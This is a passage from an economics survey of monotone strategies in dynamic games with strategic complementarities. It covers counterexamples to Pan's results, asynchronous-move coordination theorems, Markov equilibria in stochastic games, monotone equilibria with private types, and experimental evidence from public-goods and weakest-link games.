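| Commitment game in which players need particular others, and the needs are mutual | yes | every outcome |
| Order-of-moves game | yes | the least outcome |
| Order-of-moves game in which players need particular others, mutually or not | no | the least outcome, under at least one order of each length, which is also a best order |
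| Game in which players who are harder to persuade also have more influence | no | every outcome of the commitment game, and the least outcome under at least one order of moves |

Pan gives no proof, but the reason for the first row is simple. Needs are mutual if player i needs player j whenever j needs i. Players linked by mutual needs either all act or all stay out. If there are enough rounds for one member of a linked group to act first, that member can bring in the rest, and no outsider can prevent it because nobody in the group needs an outsider. By the stronger condition, the member prefers this to anything they could get by staying out.

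Both parts of the assumption matter. In Example 11, player 3 needs player 2, but player 2 doesn't need player 3, so players 1 and 2 can stop acting when player 3 commits. In Example 12, the needs are mutual, but player 3 does better by staying out while players 1 and 2 act than by acting with player 4 alone. This violates the stronger condition.

The last row includes games in which players care only about how many others act. In a modified version of Example 11, players 1 and 2 each want to act if at least one other player does, while players 3 and 4 each need all the others to act. If there are two rounds, player 4 can commit in the first round. That commitment now counts for players 1 and 2 too, so each wants to act whatever the other does. They therefore can't threaten to stop, and player 3 also acts.

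In the third row, the modeller can choose the order of moves so that nobody can make a threat. In the corrected Example 9, players 3, 4 and 5 can reward player 1 for staying out if player 1 moves first and everybody else moves second. If those three move in the first period with player 1, they can't react to player 1's choice, so player 1 acts and player 2 follows in every subgame perfect equilibrium.

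### A counterexample to the second class

The second row of the table, which covers every order-of-moves game that meets the stronger condition, is false as printed. Let player 1 move first and players 2, 3 and 4 reply together. Players 2 and 3 want to match each other, and player 4 wants to copy player 1. Player 1's payoffs are:

| Who else acts | Player 1 acts | Player 1 stays out |
|---|---|---|
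| neither player 4 nor both of 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 |
| player 4, but not both of 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| both 2 and 3, with or without 4 | 3 | 2 |

All three original conditions hold, and so does the stronger one, since player 1's best payoff is 0 where staying out is best and 1 or 3 where acting is best. In every monotone equilibrium player 1 acts and player 4 follows, so in the least outcome only players 1 and 4 act.

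But players 2 and 3 can also plan to act only if player 1 stays out. Player 1 then gets 2 by staying out and 1 by acting, so player 1 stays out and only players 2 and 3 act. This outcome is subgame perfect, and it is neither above nor below the one in which only players 1 and 4 act.

The stronger condition doesn't prevent this because it compares best payoffs, and player 1 is not playing a best reply to what the others do. Once players 2 and 3 act, player 1 would get 3 by acting. Deviation-proofness covers players who are tempted to act against their immediate interest, but neither condition covers players who are tempted to stay out when acting is in their immediate interest.

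The claim becomes true if a player's payoff from staying out does not depend on what the others do. The others then cannot reward a player for staying out, so a player who can bring in enough others by acting will act, however they would have responded to inaction. A natural example is a crowdfunding campaign in which only backers receive the product. If backers in such a campaign pledge in an assigned order, the worst outcome is the same whether or not strategies are required to be monotone.

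However, only the least equilibrium outcome is guaranteed to be the same without requiring monotone strategies. Suppose a leader wants to act only if both followers do, with u₁ = a₁(2a₂a₃ − 1), and the followers want to match each other. If the followers act only when the leader stays out, the leader gets 0 from staying out and −1 from acting. So in one subgame perfect equilibrium the followers act and the leader doesn't, although the leader would get 1 if all three acted. Requiring monotone strategies rules this out. The least outcome, in which nobody acts, is the same with or without that requirement.

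The result for constant payoffs doesn't carry over to commitment games. In Example 11, staying out always gives a payoff of 0, but with two rounds the restriction still changes the least outcome, because players 1 and 2 have not yet committed when player 3 does.

### Example 10

Pan's Example 10 shows how much an organiser's guarantee can depend on the restriction. It has seven players, and after the same repair to player 1's payoff as in Example 9 they want the following:

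- Player 1 gains 1 by acting if players 2 and 3 both act and loses 3 by acting otherwise. Player 1 also gets 2 whenever player 5 acts.
- Players 2 and 3 each want to copy player 1.
- Player 4 wants to act only if players 1, 5, 6 and 7 all do.
- Players 5, 6 and 7 each want to act if player 4 does, or if the other two of them do.

Players 1 and 4 move first, and the other five respond simultaneously. If strategies are monotone, player 1 always acts. Players 2 and 3 will follow, and player 5 will be at least as willing to act as it would be if player 1 had stayed out. Player 4 therefore acts too, knowing that this makes players 5, 6 and 7 act, so everybody acts in every monotone equilibrium.

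Subgame perfection also allows these replies:

| Players 1 and 4 choose | Players 2 and 3 | Players 5, 6 and 7 | Payoffs of players 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | stay out | act | 2, 0 |
| (1,0) | act | stay out | 1, 0 |
| (0,1) | stay out | act | 2, −1 |
| (1,1) | act | act | 3, 1 |

Players 1 and 4 each do better by staying out if the other does. So only players 5, 6 and 7 act. These three make the threat, and each would lose 1 by carrying it out.

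If players 5, 6 and 7 were moved to the first period, only players 1, 2 and 3 would be certain to take part, because players 4 to 7 would then move together and might all stay out.

Adding a third period solves the problem. Player 4 moves first, players 1, 5, 6 and 7 second, and players 2 and 3 last. Once player 4 has acted, players 5, 6 and 7 want to act whatever the others do. Player 1 wants to act too, because players 2 and 3 will follow and player 5 can't react. Player 4 therefore acts, and so does everyone else, in every subgame perfect equilibrium. In this game, assuming monotone strategies lets the organiser use two periods instead of three.

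The result also depends on the size of the reward. Suppose player 5's action is worth b to player 1 instead of 2. Comparing worst and best replies shows that player 1 gets at least 1 from acting and at most b from staying out, so the threat fails whenever b is below 1. Pan varies the same number in Example 14 and presents the jump at b = 1 as a weakness of subgame perfection, because a tiny change in payoffs adds a new equilibrium. A modeller can use this by estimating b. If player 1 clearly gains less from player 5 than from coordinating with players 2 and 3, the restriction isn't needed in this game.

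### Results that never assume monotone strategies

A separate literature shows, without assuming monotone strategies, that players coordinate on the best outcome when they can't all move at once. To compare its results, suppose each of n players gets 1 if everybody acts, 0 from staying out, and −c from acting while somebody else stays out, where c > 0.

| Timing | What takes the place of monotone strategies | When the result guarantees that everybody acts |
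|---|---|---|
| One at a time in a fixed order, with irreversible moves | backward induction | always |
| n commitment rounds | irreversible commitment and enough rounds | always |
| Two players revise at random times before a distant deadline | the deadline | always, with probability close to 1 |
| The same with three or more players, who revise equally often | the deadline and similar interests | if c is below 1/(n − 2) |
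| Two players alternate forever and are moderately patient | discounting | if c is below about 0.8, for some range of patience |
| Two very patient players move at different times forever | Markov strategies | if c is below 1 |

**Irreversible moves.** Farrell and Saloner (1985) show that an industry can't get stuck with an inferior technology standard if firms have complete information and identical preferences. They use backward induction: the last firm adopts if all the others have, the firm before it knows this, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning works for any number of players if the stage game has common interests and every player wants to act when all the others do. Acting then leads to the outcome in which everybody acts, and no player can do as well by staying out. The argument requires neither single-crossing nor deviation-proofness.

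In Gale's 1995 paper on dynamic coordination, players choose when to move. Pan calls it the closest paper to the commitment game and describes its result as efficient coordination with persistent delay. Gale focuses on discounting, whereas players in Pan's model lose nothing by waiting. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) again argues that once k players have cooperated, the next one will too.

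These results assume that players have enough time to act one after another. They give no guarantee when an organiser can offer a large group only two or three periods, the case where Pan uses monotone strategies.

Stock exchanges such as Euronext let traders post, change and withdraw orders for a while before the market opens, and only the orders still posted at the opening count. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) models this kind of preparation. Each player prepares an action that everyone can see, gets chances to change it at random times, and must play whatever action is prepared at the deadline.

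With two players and one outcome that both strictly prefer to all others, the players almost certainly end up there if the deadline is far enough away. The proof first shows that once both have prepared the best outcome, neither wants to leave it, because they might not get a chance to come back. Knowing this, either player can prepare their own part and wait for the other to follow.

Suppose each player gets a chance once a minute on average. If the deadline is ten minutes away, the probability that player 1 gets a chance and player 2 gets one after that is 1 − 11e⁻¹⁰, or about 99.95%. With two minutes left, it is about 59%. The size of c doesn't matter in the limit, because a player who takes the high action is unlikely to be the only one taking it at the deadline.

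Calcagno and colleagues stress three assumptions. Players must see each other's preparations, or the preparation phase would change nothing. They must sometimes revise at different moments, or they could stay at a bad equilibrium throughout. The number of actions must be finite, so that each player has a single best reply close to the deadline.

With three players, someone who prepares the high action can no longer be sure that the next player to move will bring everyone to that action. In one of the paper's examples, everybody gets 1 if all three choose a. If exactly one chooses a, that player gets −1 and the others get 0. In all other cases everybody gets −1. Suppose two players have prepared a and the third has not. Either of the two can secure 0 by switching to b, which leaves the other with −1. Each fears the other will do this first, so whoever gets a chance switches. The final outcome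 then depends on where the players started.

Calcagno and colleagues rule this out by requiring that players lose similar amounts from missing the best outcome. For the game in the table, with equally frequent chances, their condition is c < 1/(n − 2), so the loss must be below 1 with three players and below 1/8 with ten. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary in games with strategic complementarities, since the example with a and b violates single-crossing.

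They also study two-player games with two equilibria, each of which is the favourite of one player. Such games can have strategic complementarities but lack common interests, so Pan's theorems don't cover them. Here too the deadline almost always selects one equilibrium. If the payoffs are symmetric, the player who gets fewer chances to revise gets their favourite equilibrium, because the other has to adapt to an action that is unlikely to change.

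**Identical interests.** Lagunoff and Matsui study games in which two players with identical payoffs take turns forever. Each player keeps their action until their next turn, and both receive payoffs every period. Lagunoff and Matsui prove that players who have reached the best outcome never leave it. Retaliation fails because it hurts the player who retaliates just as much. Let u* be the payoff from the best outcome, v the lowest payoff that any equilibrium gives once the players have reached it, and δ the weight on the next period relative to the current one. The player whose turn it is can keep the same action, which gives u* now and at least v from the next period on. So v ≥ (1 − δ)u* + δv, which implies v ≥ u*.

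If the players are patient enough, they also move to the best outcome from any other outcome, because the later gain outweighs the temporary loss. The result extends to any finite number of players and to random turns, as long as only one player moves at a time. If the players always moved simultaneously, they could repeat a bad equilibrium forever.

The game in the table doesn't have identical interests, because a player who acts alone loses c while the other gets 0. For such games Lagunoff and Matsui have a weaker result that requires players to be moderately patient. If c is 0.5, their condition holds when δ is between 1/3 and 1/2. Less patient players may not accept the temporary loss from acting first, and more patient players may be swayed by promises and threats about the distant future. Lagunoff and Matsui point out that a 1995 theorem by Dutta applies to very patient players whose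 interests differ even slightly, so equilibria can give them almost any feasible payoffs above what each can secure alone.

Calcagno and colleagues report that Dutta's 2012 paper shows convergence to the best outcome in common-interest games when players move at different times in a fixed order. They add that a 2005 paper by Takahashi proves that the subgame perfect equilibrium is unique in a similar setting.

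*On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination* shows that when two players are patient, every Markov perfect equilibrium ends up at the best equilibrium of the stage game if and only if that equilibrium is also risk dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, an action is risk dominant if it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. In the game in the table, acting against such an opponent gives an average payoff of (1 − c)/2 and staying out gives 0, so acting is risk dominant if c is below 1.

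If a player loses 2 by acting alone, two players who revise at random times before a distant deadline still end up acting, but two patient players without a deadline may not. So a modeller can't expect coordination just because players move at different times. The result also depends on whether the game ends and how much a player stands to lose by going first.

In *Coordination via Delay*, Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2020) replace monotone strategies with reasoning about intentions. Players choose between a safe action and one with a higher payoff if everyone takes it, and they may wait before choosing. A player who wanted the safe action could have taken it at once, so waiting suggests that the player intends to choose the other. This inference can support coordination even though waiting doesn't commit anyone to an action.

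## Games with state variables or private information

In a game with many rounds, the history soon becomes too long to work with, so economists usually shorten it in one of two ways. If the past matters only through some current condition, such as a firm's capital stock or the number of users a network already has, they let strategies depend on that condition, called the state. If players have private information, they treat past actions as evidence of what the others know.

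In both literatures, some results show that every equilibrium is in monotone strategies, but many more show only that at least one is. Some papers impose monotonicity.

### From histories to states

In a stochastic game, the players observe the state each period, choose actions simultaneously, and receive payoffs. The state and the actions determine both the payoffs and the probabilities of next period's state. A Markov strategy specifies an action for each state, and the question is whether equilibrium actions rise with the state.

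A strategy that increases in the state may not increase in the history of play. Suppose two fishing fleets each choose how much to catch, and catch more when there are more fish. Their strategies increase in the state, which is the fish stock. But a larger catch today leaves fewer fish, so both fleets catch less tomorrow. For a strategy to increase in the history as well, the state must increase with past actions, as an installed base does when firms invest in it.

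### Losing complementarity between two stages

Suppose two firms first decide whether to invest in upgrading a shared network, and then whether to join it. In the first stage, firm i gets aᵢ(aⱼ − 1.5), so a lone investor loses 1.5 and two investors lose 0.5 each. In the second stage, it gets bᵢ(2bⱼ + 2s − 1), where s is 1 if the upgrade succeeded and 0 otherwise. Payoffs in both stages have increasing differences, and each firm benefits from a higher state and from the other's higher actions.

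Without the upgrade, a firm that joins alone loses 1, and two firms that join get 1 each. With the upgrade, each firm joins regardless of what the other does, and both get 3. If the firms always play the highest equilibrium, the upgrade raises each firm's payoff by 2.

The upgrade succeeds if both firms invest, fails if neither does, and succeeds with probability q if only one does. A firm's total gain from investing is 2q − 1.5 if the other firm doesn't invest and 2(1 − q) − 0.5 if it does.

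| Probability of success with one investor | Gain from investing if the other firm doesn't | Gain from investing if the other firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

When one investor is enough, each firm wants to invest only if the other doesn't. If firm 2 moved after firm 1, it would respond to the higher action with the lower one, even though each stage on its own is a game of strategic complementarities.

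We can avoid this problem by assuming that a firm's investment raises the probability of the high state at least as much when the other firm also invests. In this example, that requires 1 − q ≥ q, or q ≤ 0.5. When q is between 0.5 and 0.75, the assumption fails, but the complementarity in current payoffs is still strong enough to compensate. Unlike this compensation, the assumption works no matter how much the upgrade is worth.

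### The general conditions

Watanabe and Yamashita (2017), in *Existence of a Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Markov Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend this to any finite number of periods, with finitely many actions and states. They make four assumptions about each player's payoff in a period:

- The player's own choices complement each other.
- The gain from a higher action rises with the others' actions.
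- The gain from a higher action rises with the state.
- The payoff itself rises with the state and with the others' actions.

They then make the same four assumptions about transitions, replacing the payoff with the probability that next period's state lies in a given increasing set. A set of states is increasing if it contains every state above any of its members. For example, the states in which the installed base is at least 3 form an increasing set.

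The proof works backwards from the last period, where the first three payoff assumptions make the greatest equilibrium rise with the state. The fourth makes each player's equilibrium payoff rise too, so the value of entering the last period increases with the state. With finitely many states, any increasing function is a constant plus a sum of positive rewards, each received when the state is in a particular increasing set. The expected future payoff therefore has the complementarities assumed for transitions, and the previous period satisfies the same conditions as the last one. If the value fell with the state, the same transition assumption would make the players' actions substitutes.

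This shows that a monotone equilibrium exists. Other Markov equilibria may be decreasing in the state, as in the earlier example of a threat by two matching followers. If the upgrade adds only 0.5 to the return from joining, (0,0) and (1,1) are both equilibria with or without the upgrade, so the firms may join the old network but not the upgraded one.

The transition assumption also rules out some simple state variables. It fails, for example, when the state is the number of firms that have invested, because the first investment raises the probability that the count is at least 1 from zero to one and the second doesn't raise it further. It fails for the same reason when the state is the list of players who have acted, so a modeller can't apply the theorem to a commitment game or an order-of-moves game by treating the history as the state.

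Watanabe and Yamashita's own application has this problem. Their firms compete on price, and each invests in the appeal of its own product, with independent chances of success. If investing gives a firm an even chance of improving its product, the probability that at least one product improves is 0 if neither firm invests, 0.5 if one does and 0.75 if both do, so the second firm's investment adds less than the first's. The conclusion that prices and investment rise with the products' appeal may still hold, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

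### Complementarity in the value of the future

*Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games* (Vives, 2006), a working paper that appeared as an article in 2009, takes a different approach. It gives conditions under which the value functions of the highest and lowest Markov perfect equilibria have complementarities, so that equilibrium actions rise with the state.

Vives and Vravosinos explain the two-stage case. Let every pair of variables in a player's payoff be complementary, whether they are first-stage or second-stage actions. The payoff as seen from the first stage is then supermodular under two further conditions:

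1. It is increasing and convex in each rival's second-stage action.
2. Each rival's second-stage equilibrium action is supermodular in the first-stage actions, so one player's first-stage action affects it at least as much when the others have acted high.

Pan's free-riding game violates the second condition because one earlier action is enough to bring in player 3, and a second has no further effect. If player 3 instead joined only when both of the others acted, player 1 would lose 1 by acting without player 2 and gain 1 by acting with player 2, so complementarity would still hold.

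Convexity matters when later players can respond by different amounts. Suppose player 3 invests one unit for each earlier player who acted. If player 1 values the second unit less than the first, player 2's high action reduces player 1's incentive to act. Diminishing returns are common in economics, so the convexity condition excludes many applications.

Complementarity within a period can turn into substitution over time. *Strategic incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Jun and Vives, 2004) studies two firms that bear adjustment costs. According to Vives and Vravosinos, when the firms compete on price and changing production is costly, prices are complements within a period, but an increase in one firm's state today lowers its rival's state tomorrow. When changing prices is costly instead, complementarity persists. Checking that prices are complements in a single period is therefore not enough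 to predict the direction of later replies.

### Games without a last period

Backward induction needs a last period. For games without one, the standard result is from Curtat (1996). As Vives and Vravosinos summarise it, Curtat assumes that each period's payoffs are smooth, with complementarities and positive spillovers, and that transitions are smooth, complementary and increasing in actions and states. Curtat also assumes diagonal dominance in payoffs and transitions, which roughly means that a player's incentive to raise their action weakens when everyone's actions rise by the same amount. Under these assumptions, the game has a stationary Markov equilibrium, in which strategies don't depend on the date and values rise with the state.

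Diagonal dominance makes the equilibrium within each period unique. Amir's *Complementarity and diagonal dominance in discounted stochastic games* uses this to prove that the finite-horizon game has only one Markov equilibrium, in which actions and values rise with the state. It is also the only subgame perfect equilibrium, because backward induction gives the players a game with a single solution after every history. Monotonicity is therefore derived, but the condition excludes the coordination problems that make monotone strategies controversial. For example, it excludes two followers who want to match each other, because each has more reason to act when both of their actions rise.

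In *Discounted stochastic games with strategic complementarities*, Amir drops the reliance on concave payoffs and still finds equilibria in which strategies increase with the state, possibly in jumps. Applications include learning by doing, network effects and resource extraction.

*A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2014) separates the existence of equilibrium from its monotonicity. It keeps positive spillovers and complementarity between players' actions, but does not at first assume a link between actions and the state. Instead, it restricts transitions. With some probability, next period's state is 0, where payoffs are zero forever. Otherwise the state is drawn from one of several distributions. Actions affect only the probabilities of state 0 and of each distribution, and the probability of each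 distribution must be increasing and supermodular in the actions.

The expected future payoff is then a sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a nonnegative average value. It has complementarities even if the value doesn't rise with the state. To compute the least equilibrium, Balbus and colleagues start by assuming that future payoffs are zero, find the lowest equilibrium in each state, use its payoffs as the new guess for future payoffs, and repeat. Iterating down from the highest possible payoff gives the greatest equilibrium.

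The least and greatest equilibria need not rise with the state. Partners might work hard while their business is struggling and relax once it is rich, even though each partner's effort encourages the other's. To get monotone strategies, Balbus and colleagues assume that the gain from a higher action rises with the state, in both payoffs and transitions, which is not true in this example. They also assume that payoffs and the distributions of future states improve with the state. Both equilibria then rise with the state.

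One example is a partnership in which each of two partners works or quits. The probability that it continues is the average of the partners' current returns, which lie between 0 and 1, multiplied by 0 if neither works, ¼ if one works and 1 if both work. The second partner's effort therefore adds three times as much to this probability as the first's. Even if both always work, the partnership survives each period with probability one half on average, so it eventually ends. This is a limitation for modelling a lasting industry, although the theory allows for states from which collapse is impossible.

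| Result | Horizon | Markov equilibria that rise with the state | Status of monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and Yamashita | finite | the greatest | available |
| Vives | finite | the greatest and the least | available |
| Amir, with diagonal dominance | finite | the only one | derived |
| Amir, without concavity | finite or infinite | at least one | available |
| Balbus and colleagues, with action–state complementarity | infinite | the greatest and the least | available |

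In games with thousands of players, there are too many individual states to track. In *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, Adlakha and Johari (2010) let each player respond only to its own state and the long-run distribution of the others' states. They find a largest and a smallest equilibrium among those in which a player's action never falls as its own state rises. The comparison covers only these monotone equilibria, but they also prove that such equilibria exist.

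### Private types when everybody moves at once

A player's type is what the player privately knows, such as a firm's costs or a demand forecast. A strategy now assigns an action to each type, and "monotone" means monotone in the type rather than in the history.

*Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Van Zandt and Vives, 2007) provides the benchmark for games with simultaneous moves. In addition to strategic complementarities, it assumes that a player's gain from a higher action rises with everybody's types, and that a player with a higher type expects the others' types to be higher. If the others' actions rise with their types, a player with a higher type therefore gains more from a higher action and also expects higher actions from the others, so the player's highest and lowest best replies rise with type. As in games without types, repeated best replies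 from the highest and lowest actions then lead to a greatest and a least equilibrium in which every strategy is monotone.

Equilibria between the greatest and the least need not be monotone. Suppose two players want to match each other's actions and both see the same temperature reading, which does not affect their payoffs. All the conditions hold, though some only weakly. In the greatest equilibrium both players act at every temperature, and in the least neither ever acts. But it is also an equilibrium for both to act only when it is cold, in which case their actions decrease in their type, the temperature reading. The reading has the same role as the leader's action in the earlier example with two followers.

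The gap closes when the greatest and least equilibria coincide. Vives and Vravosinos describe how this happens in global games, where each player receives a slightly noisy signal of some fundamental, such as a bank's solvency. If complementarities are not too strong given the players' uncertainty about each other, there is only one equilibrium and it is monotone in type, so monotonicity is derived rather than assumed.

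### High actions as good news

When players move in sequence, later players can learn about types from earlier actions. Their replies may then increase with the history even if earlier actions don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

Suppose a leader knows the quality θ of a project, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The leader gets θ − 0.5 from investing, plus 0.2 if a follower joins. The follower gets θ − 0.6 from joining but doesn't know θ. If the follower joins only after seeing the leader invest, the leader invests whenever θ is at least 0.3. The average quality is then 0.65 after an investment and 0.15 after none, so the follower's plan is optimal. The other three pure plans fail because the leader still invests only in the better projects, so the follower would do better to join after an investment and stay out otherwise. Leaving aside randomised strategies, the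 follower's increasing response therefore follows from equilibrium in this example and need not be assumed.

The followers' response need no longer be monotone when there are two of them and they also want to match each other. Suppose each follower's return from joining is 1 + θ − 0.6 if the other joins and −1 + θ − 0.6 if not, and the leader gets the 0.2 only if both join. The followers can plan to join if the leader doesn't invest and stay out if the leader does. The leader then invests only when θ is at least 0.7, so average quality is 0.85 after an investment and 0.35 after none. In either case, joining together and staying out together are both equilibria for the followers. Nobody therefore gains by deviating, even though the followers stay out after very good news.

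### Monotone equilibria in dynamic games with types

Mensch distinguishes strategies that rise with a player's own type after a given history (monotone "within subgames") from strategies that rise with the history for a given type (monotone "across subgames"). In this reference, "monotone" means the second kind. The solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires players to choose optimally after every history given their beliefs, and to update them by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

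The main theorem covers games with private information in which players observe all past actions, types are one-dimensional, and there are finitely many actions before the last period. If each player's best replies to monotone strategies always increase with type in the strong set order, the game has an equilibrium in which strategies are monotone in type.

The proof is difficult because beliefs depend on the strategies. Monotone strategies help because the types that choose a given action form an interval, so an observer who sees the action only has to restrict the original distribution to that interval. Monotonicity also determines what to believe after an unexpected action. If types below 0.5 choose action 1, types above 0.5 choose action 3, and a player unexpectedly chooses 2, the others in Mensch's equilibrium conclude that this player's type is exactly 0.5. This is because, if a few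 types did start to choose 2 without breaking monotonicity, they would have to be near 0.5.

Predicting what that player will do next is still a problem. If types below 0.5 later choose 1 and types above 0.5 later choose 2, a prediction based on types just below 0.5 differs from one based on types just above it. A tiny change in strategy can therefore make the others' expectations jump, and the fixed-point arguments that establish existence don't allow such jumps. Mensch solves this by stretching the remaining interval of types so that it again runs from 0 to 1, and letting strategies depend on a type's position in the stretched interval. An earlier version of the paper calls the device that fixes these beliefs a "belief mapping". This mapping turns the dynamic game into a static one, to which Mensch applies the existence theorem from Reny (2011), *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy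 Equilibria in Bayesian Games*.

The theorem assumes that best replies rise with type, and in dynamic games that is hard to guarantee. Mensch gives an example with three periods, supermodular payoffs and independent types that has no monotone equilibrium:

- Player 1's type lies between 0 and 2. Player 1 first chooses a low or high action, and higher types gain more from the high one.
- Player 2 then chooses low or high, wanting to keep up with player 1's next move, which is higher for higher types. Player 2 also gains more from choosing high if player 2's own type is high. That type is 0 with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.49, and otherwise somewhere in between.
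- Player 3 wants to act only if player 2's type is probably above a half. High types of player 1 care a great deal about whether player 3 acts.

Suppose player 1 follows the natural monotone strategy of choosing high when the type is above 0.5. If player 1 chooses high, player 2 expects the next move to be high and chooses high regardless of type. Player 3 then learns nothing about player 2's type, puts the chance that it is high at 49.5%, and does not act. If player 1 chooses low, player 2 chooses high only with a type above about 0.89, so player 3 takes a high choice as proof of a high type and acts. This happens about 49% of the time. Player 3's action is worth 6.4 to player 1's highest type, so by choosing low that type gains about 3.1 in expectation and loses 1.5. That type therefore deviates, so the strategy is not part of an equilibrium, and Mensch proves that no other monotone equilibrium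 exists.

Complementarity in every payoff wasn't enough because higher earlier actions made a later high action less informative. Mensch offers three ways to avoid this. Players can be short-lived, so nothing after their move affects them. The game can be a stopping game, such as an auction in which bidders drop out, where the future matters only to those who stay in. Or the game can have just two periods, with independent types and payoffs that are supermodular in actions and have increasing differences between actions and types.

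The two-period case is the most useful for leader-and-follower models because second-period actions in the resulting equilibrium rise with both a player's type and the first-period actions. But the result shows only that such an equilibrium exists, so a paper that analyses it alone in a game with several followers has still selected one equilibrium.

### Do monotone equilibria survive small mistakes?

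An equilibrium that is monotone in types can still be implausible. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* gives the example of a first-price auction with whole-number bids from 0 to 8, in which bidder 1's value is at most 5 and bidder 2's is at least 7. It is an equilibrium for bidder 1 always to bid 5 and bidder 2 always to bid 6, and these strategies are monotone because they are constant. But bidding 5 is weakly dominated for bidder 1, who can never profit from it and would do better bidding 0 if bidder 2 also bid 0. An equilibrium is admissible only if (almost) no type plays a weakly dominated action.

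The usual conditions for a monotone equilibrium do not guarantee an admissible one. In the paper's first counterexample, player 1 makes two yes-or-no choices, and the only undominated combinations are (0,1) and (1,0). Neither is higher than the other, so an admissible monotone strategy has to use the same one for every type. But player 2's best reply to each combination makes player 1 prefer the other, so no admissible monotone equilibrium exists.

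The second counterexample has only two actions per player, 1 and 2, and satisfies single-crossing. In its only monotone equilibrium, player 2 chooses action 1 with probability 7/8. Player 1's gain from choosing 2 rises with type at a rate of 1/6 when player 2 chooses 1, and falls at a rate of 7/6 when player 2 chooses 2. The two effects cancel when weighted by 7/8 and 1/8, and every type of player 1 is indifferent. If player 2 is equally likely to make a small mistake in either direction, action 2 becomes slightly more common, and only low types of player 1 want the higher action. No other pattern of small mistakes supports the equilibrium.

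*Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* proves that some monotone equilibrium is robust to small mistakes if payoffs are supermodular in a player's own choices and have increasing differences between actions and types. Increasing differences means that the gain from a higher action never falls as type rises. The assumptions apply to a player's expected payoff when the others use monotone strategies, and supermodular games with affiliated types satisfy them. (Types are affiliated if, roughly, a high type for one player makes high types for the others more likely.) A modeller who has checked only single-crossing can't rely on this result.

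The theorem covers simultaneous-move games, and it doesn't imply that equilibria that survive small mistakes are monotone. The two players who act only when it is cold each strictly prefer to match the other at every temperature, so small mistakes don't change either player's choice.

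## How people respond to earlier moves in experiments

Experimenters have run many games in which players see earlier moves before they choose, so there is some evidence on whether they choose higher actions after higher earlier moves. But records of play can miss threats that work, because those threats are never carried out. If a leader plays low because followers would stop acting after a high move, the record doesn't show that they would have stopped.

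Some experimenters use the strategy method, in which each person states what they would do after every history they might face, and the computer then plays the game for money using these answers. This method records whole strategies, whereas other experiments record only replies to the histories that came up.

### Replies that rise

*Sequential equilibrium in monotone games* (Choi, Gale and Kariv, 2008) studied a game close to a commitment game. Groups of three pay for a shared good over several periods, nobody can take a contribution back, and everyone sees all earlier contributions. Several features of the data matched a Markov perfect equilibrium in which identical players behave alike. This doesn't show that players give more when others have given more, because in any equilibrium players stop giving once the good is paid for.

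Choi, Gale and colleagues (2008), in *Network Architecture, Salience and Coordination*, used the same procedure but varied which players could see each other's earlier moves. Their 420 students played 25 games each, in groups of three that changed at random. In each game, a player had one token, which they could give in any of three periods or keep. The public good cost two tokens and was worth two tokens to every member, including those who gave nothing.

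In one version, player B could see player C, and player A could see only B. In the second period, B gave 54.2% of the time if C had already given and 12.0% of the time if not. In another version, where A could see only B, and B and C could see no one, A gave 40.6% of the time after seeing B give and 23.3% otherwise. These rates count only players who still had their token.

Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), in *Giving Little by Little*, studied 300 students, also in groups of three. Each player had six chips in each of 15 games. A player earned 10 cents for each chip kept, and every member earned 5 cents for each chip given to the group, up to a total of 12. In some sessions, everyone also got a 10-cent bonus if the group reached 12. Some groups had one round to give. Others had four rounds and saw the group's total after each, while control groups had four rounds but saw nothing until the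 end.

The table shows how often players gave in the second round or period, depending on whether the others they could observe had given in the first. The table also sorts players in the control group by what the others had done, although these players didn't know what that was.

| Experiment | Gave if others had given | Gave if others had not |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, B watching C | 54.2% | 12.0% |
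| Duffy and colleagues, with bonus | 44.3% | 17.0% |
| Duffy and colleagues, no bonus | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| Duffy and colleagues, no bonus, totals hidden | 22.1% | 16.0% |

The last row helps check whether players were responding to their partners. Giving declined over the 15 games, so players in early games were more likely both to give and to have partners who gave, even without responding to them. This might explain the gap of 6 percentage points in the control group. The gap was 28 points when players could see the total, so most of that larger gap does seem to be a response.

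The second round also gives the cleanest comparison, because the others' record is then only one round long. For later rounds, Duffy and colleagues sort players only by what the others did in the previous round, so the comparisons mix histories that can be ranked position by position with some that can't.

People's tendency to give more after others gave more did not clearly raise total giving. Without the bonus, groups gave an average of 5.16 chips when they saw the totals and 4.15 when they didn't, a difference that was at most marginally significant. Groups with only one round gave 2.65. Duffy and colleagues suspect that extra rounds help partly because some people give now and then whatever the others do, and they have four chances to do so instead of one.

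Complementarity in the money payoffs can't explain these replies either. Without the bonus, a chip given away costs 10 cents and returns 5, so a player who cares only about money never gives. Many people still use a monotone strategy, giving more when others do, and economists call them conditional cooperators. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) elicited contribution plans in games with a range of incentives and classified a quarter of participants in the standard game as "strong" conditional cooperators.

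### Whole plans in weakest-link games

The best evidence on strategies comes from weakest-link games, in which the high choice pays off only if every player makes it. Jin and colleagues tested their theory of waiting as a signal in such a game. Four players each choose high or low. Low always pays 45 points, while high pays 55 if all four choose it and 5 otherwise, so choosing high is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 80% sure that the other three will choose it too.

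In the main version, a player could choose low at once and irrevocably, or wait. Those who waited learned whether anybody had chosen low, and then made their own choice. This is a commitment game with the binding action reversed. The 84 students in this version played 15 rounds in fixed groups and stated a full plan each time:

- More than 70% waited, then chose high if nobody had chosen low, and low otherwise.
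- About 15% chose low at once.
- About 10% waited and then chose low in either case.

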